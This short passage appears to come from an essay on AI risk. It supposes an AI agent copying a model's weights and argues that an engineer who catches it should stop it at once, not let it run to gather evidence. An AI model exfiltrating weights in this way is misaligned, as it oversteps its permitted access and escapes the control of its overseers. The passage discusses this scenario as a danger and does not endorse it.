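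An engineer inside a company who favours a halt might also be tempted to let an agent keep copying a model's weights for another ten minutes, because the log would then be far more convincing. She should stop the agent immediately, because she can't know that she will still be able to in ten minutes.
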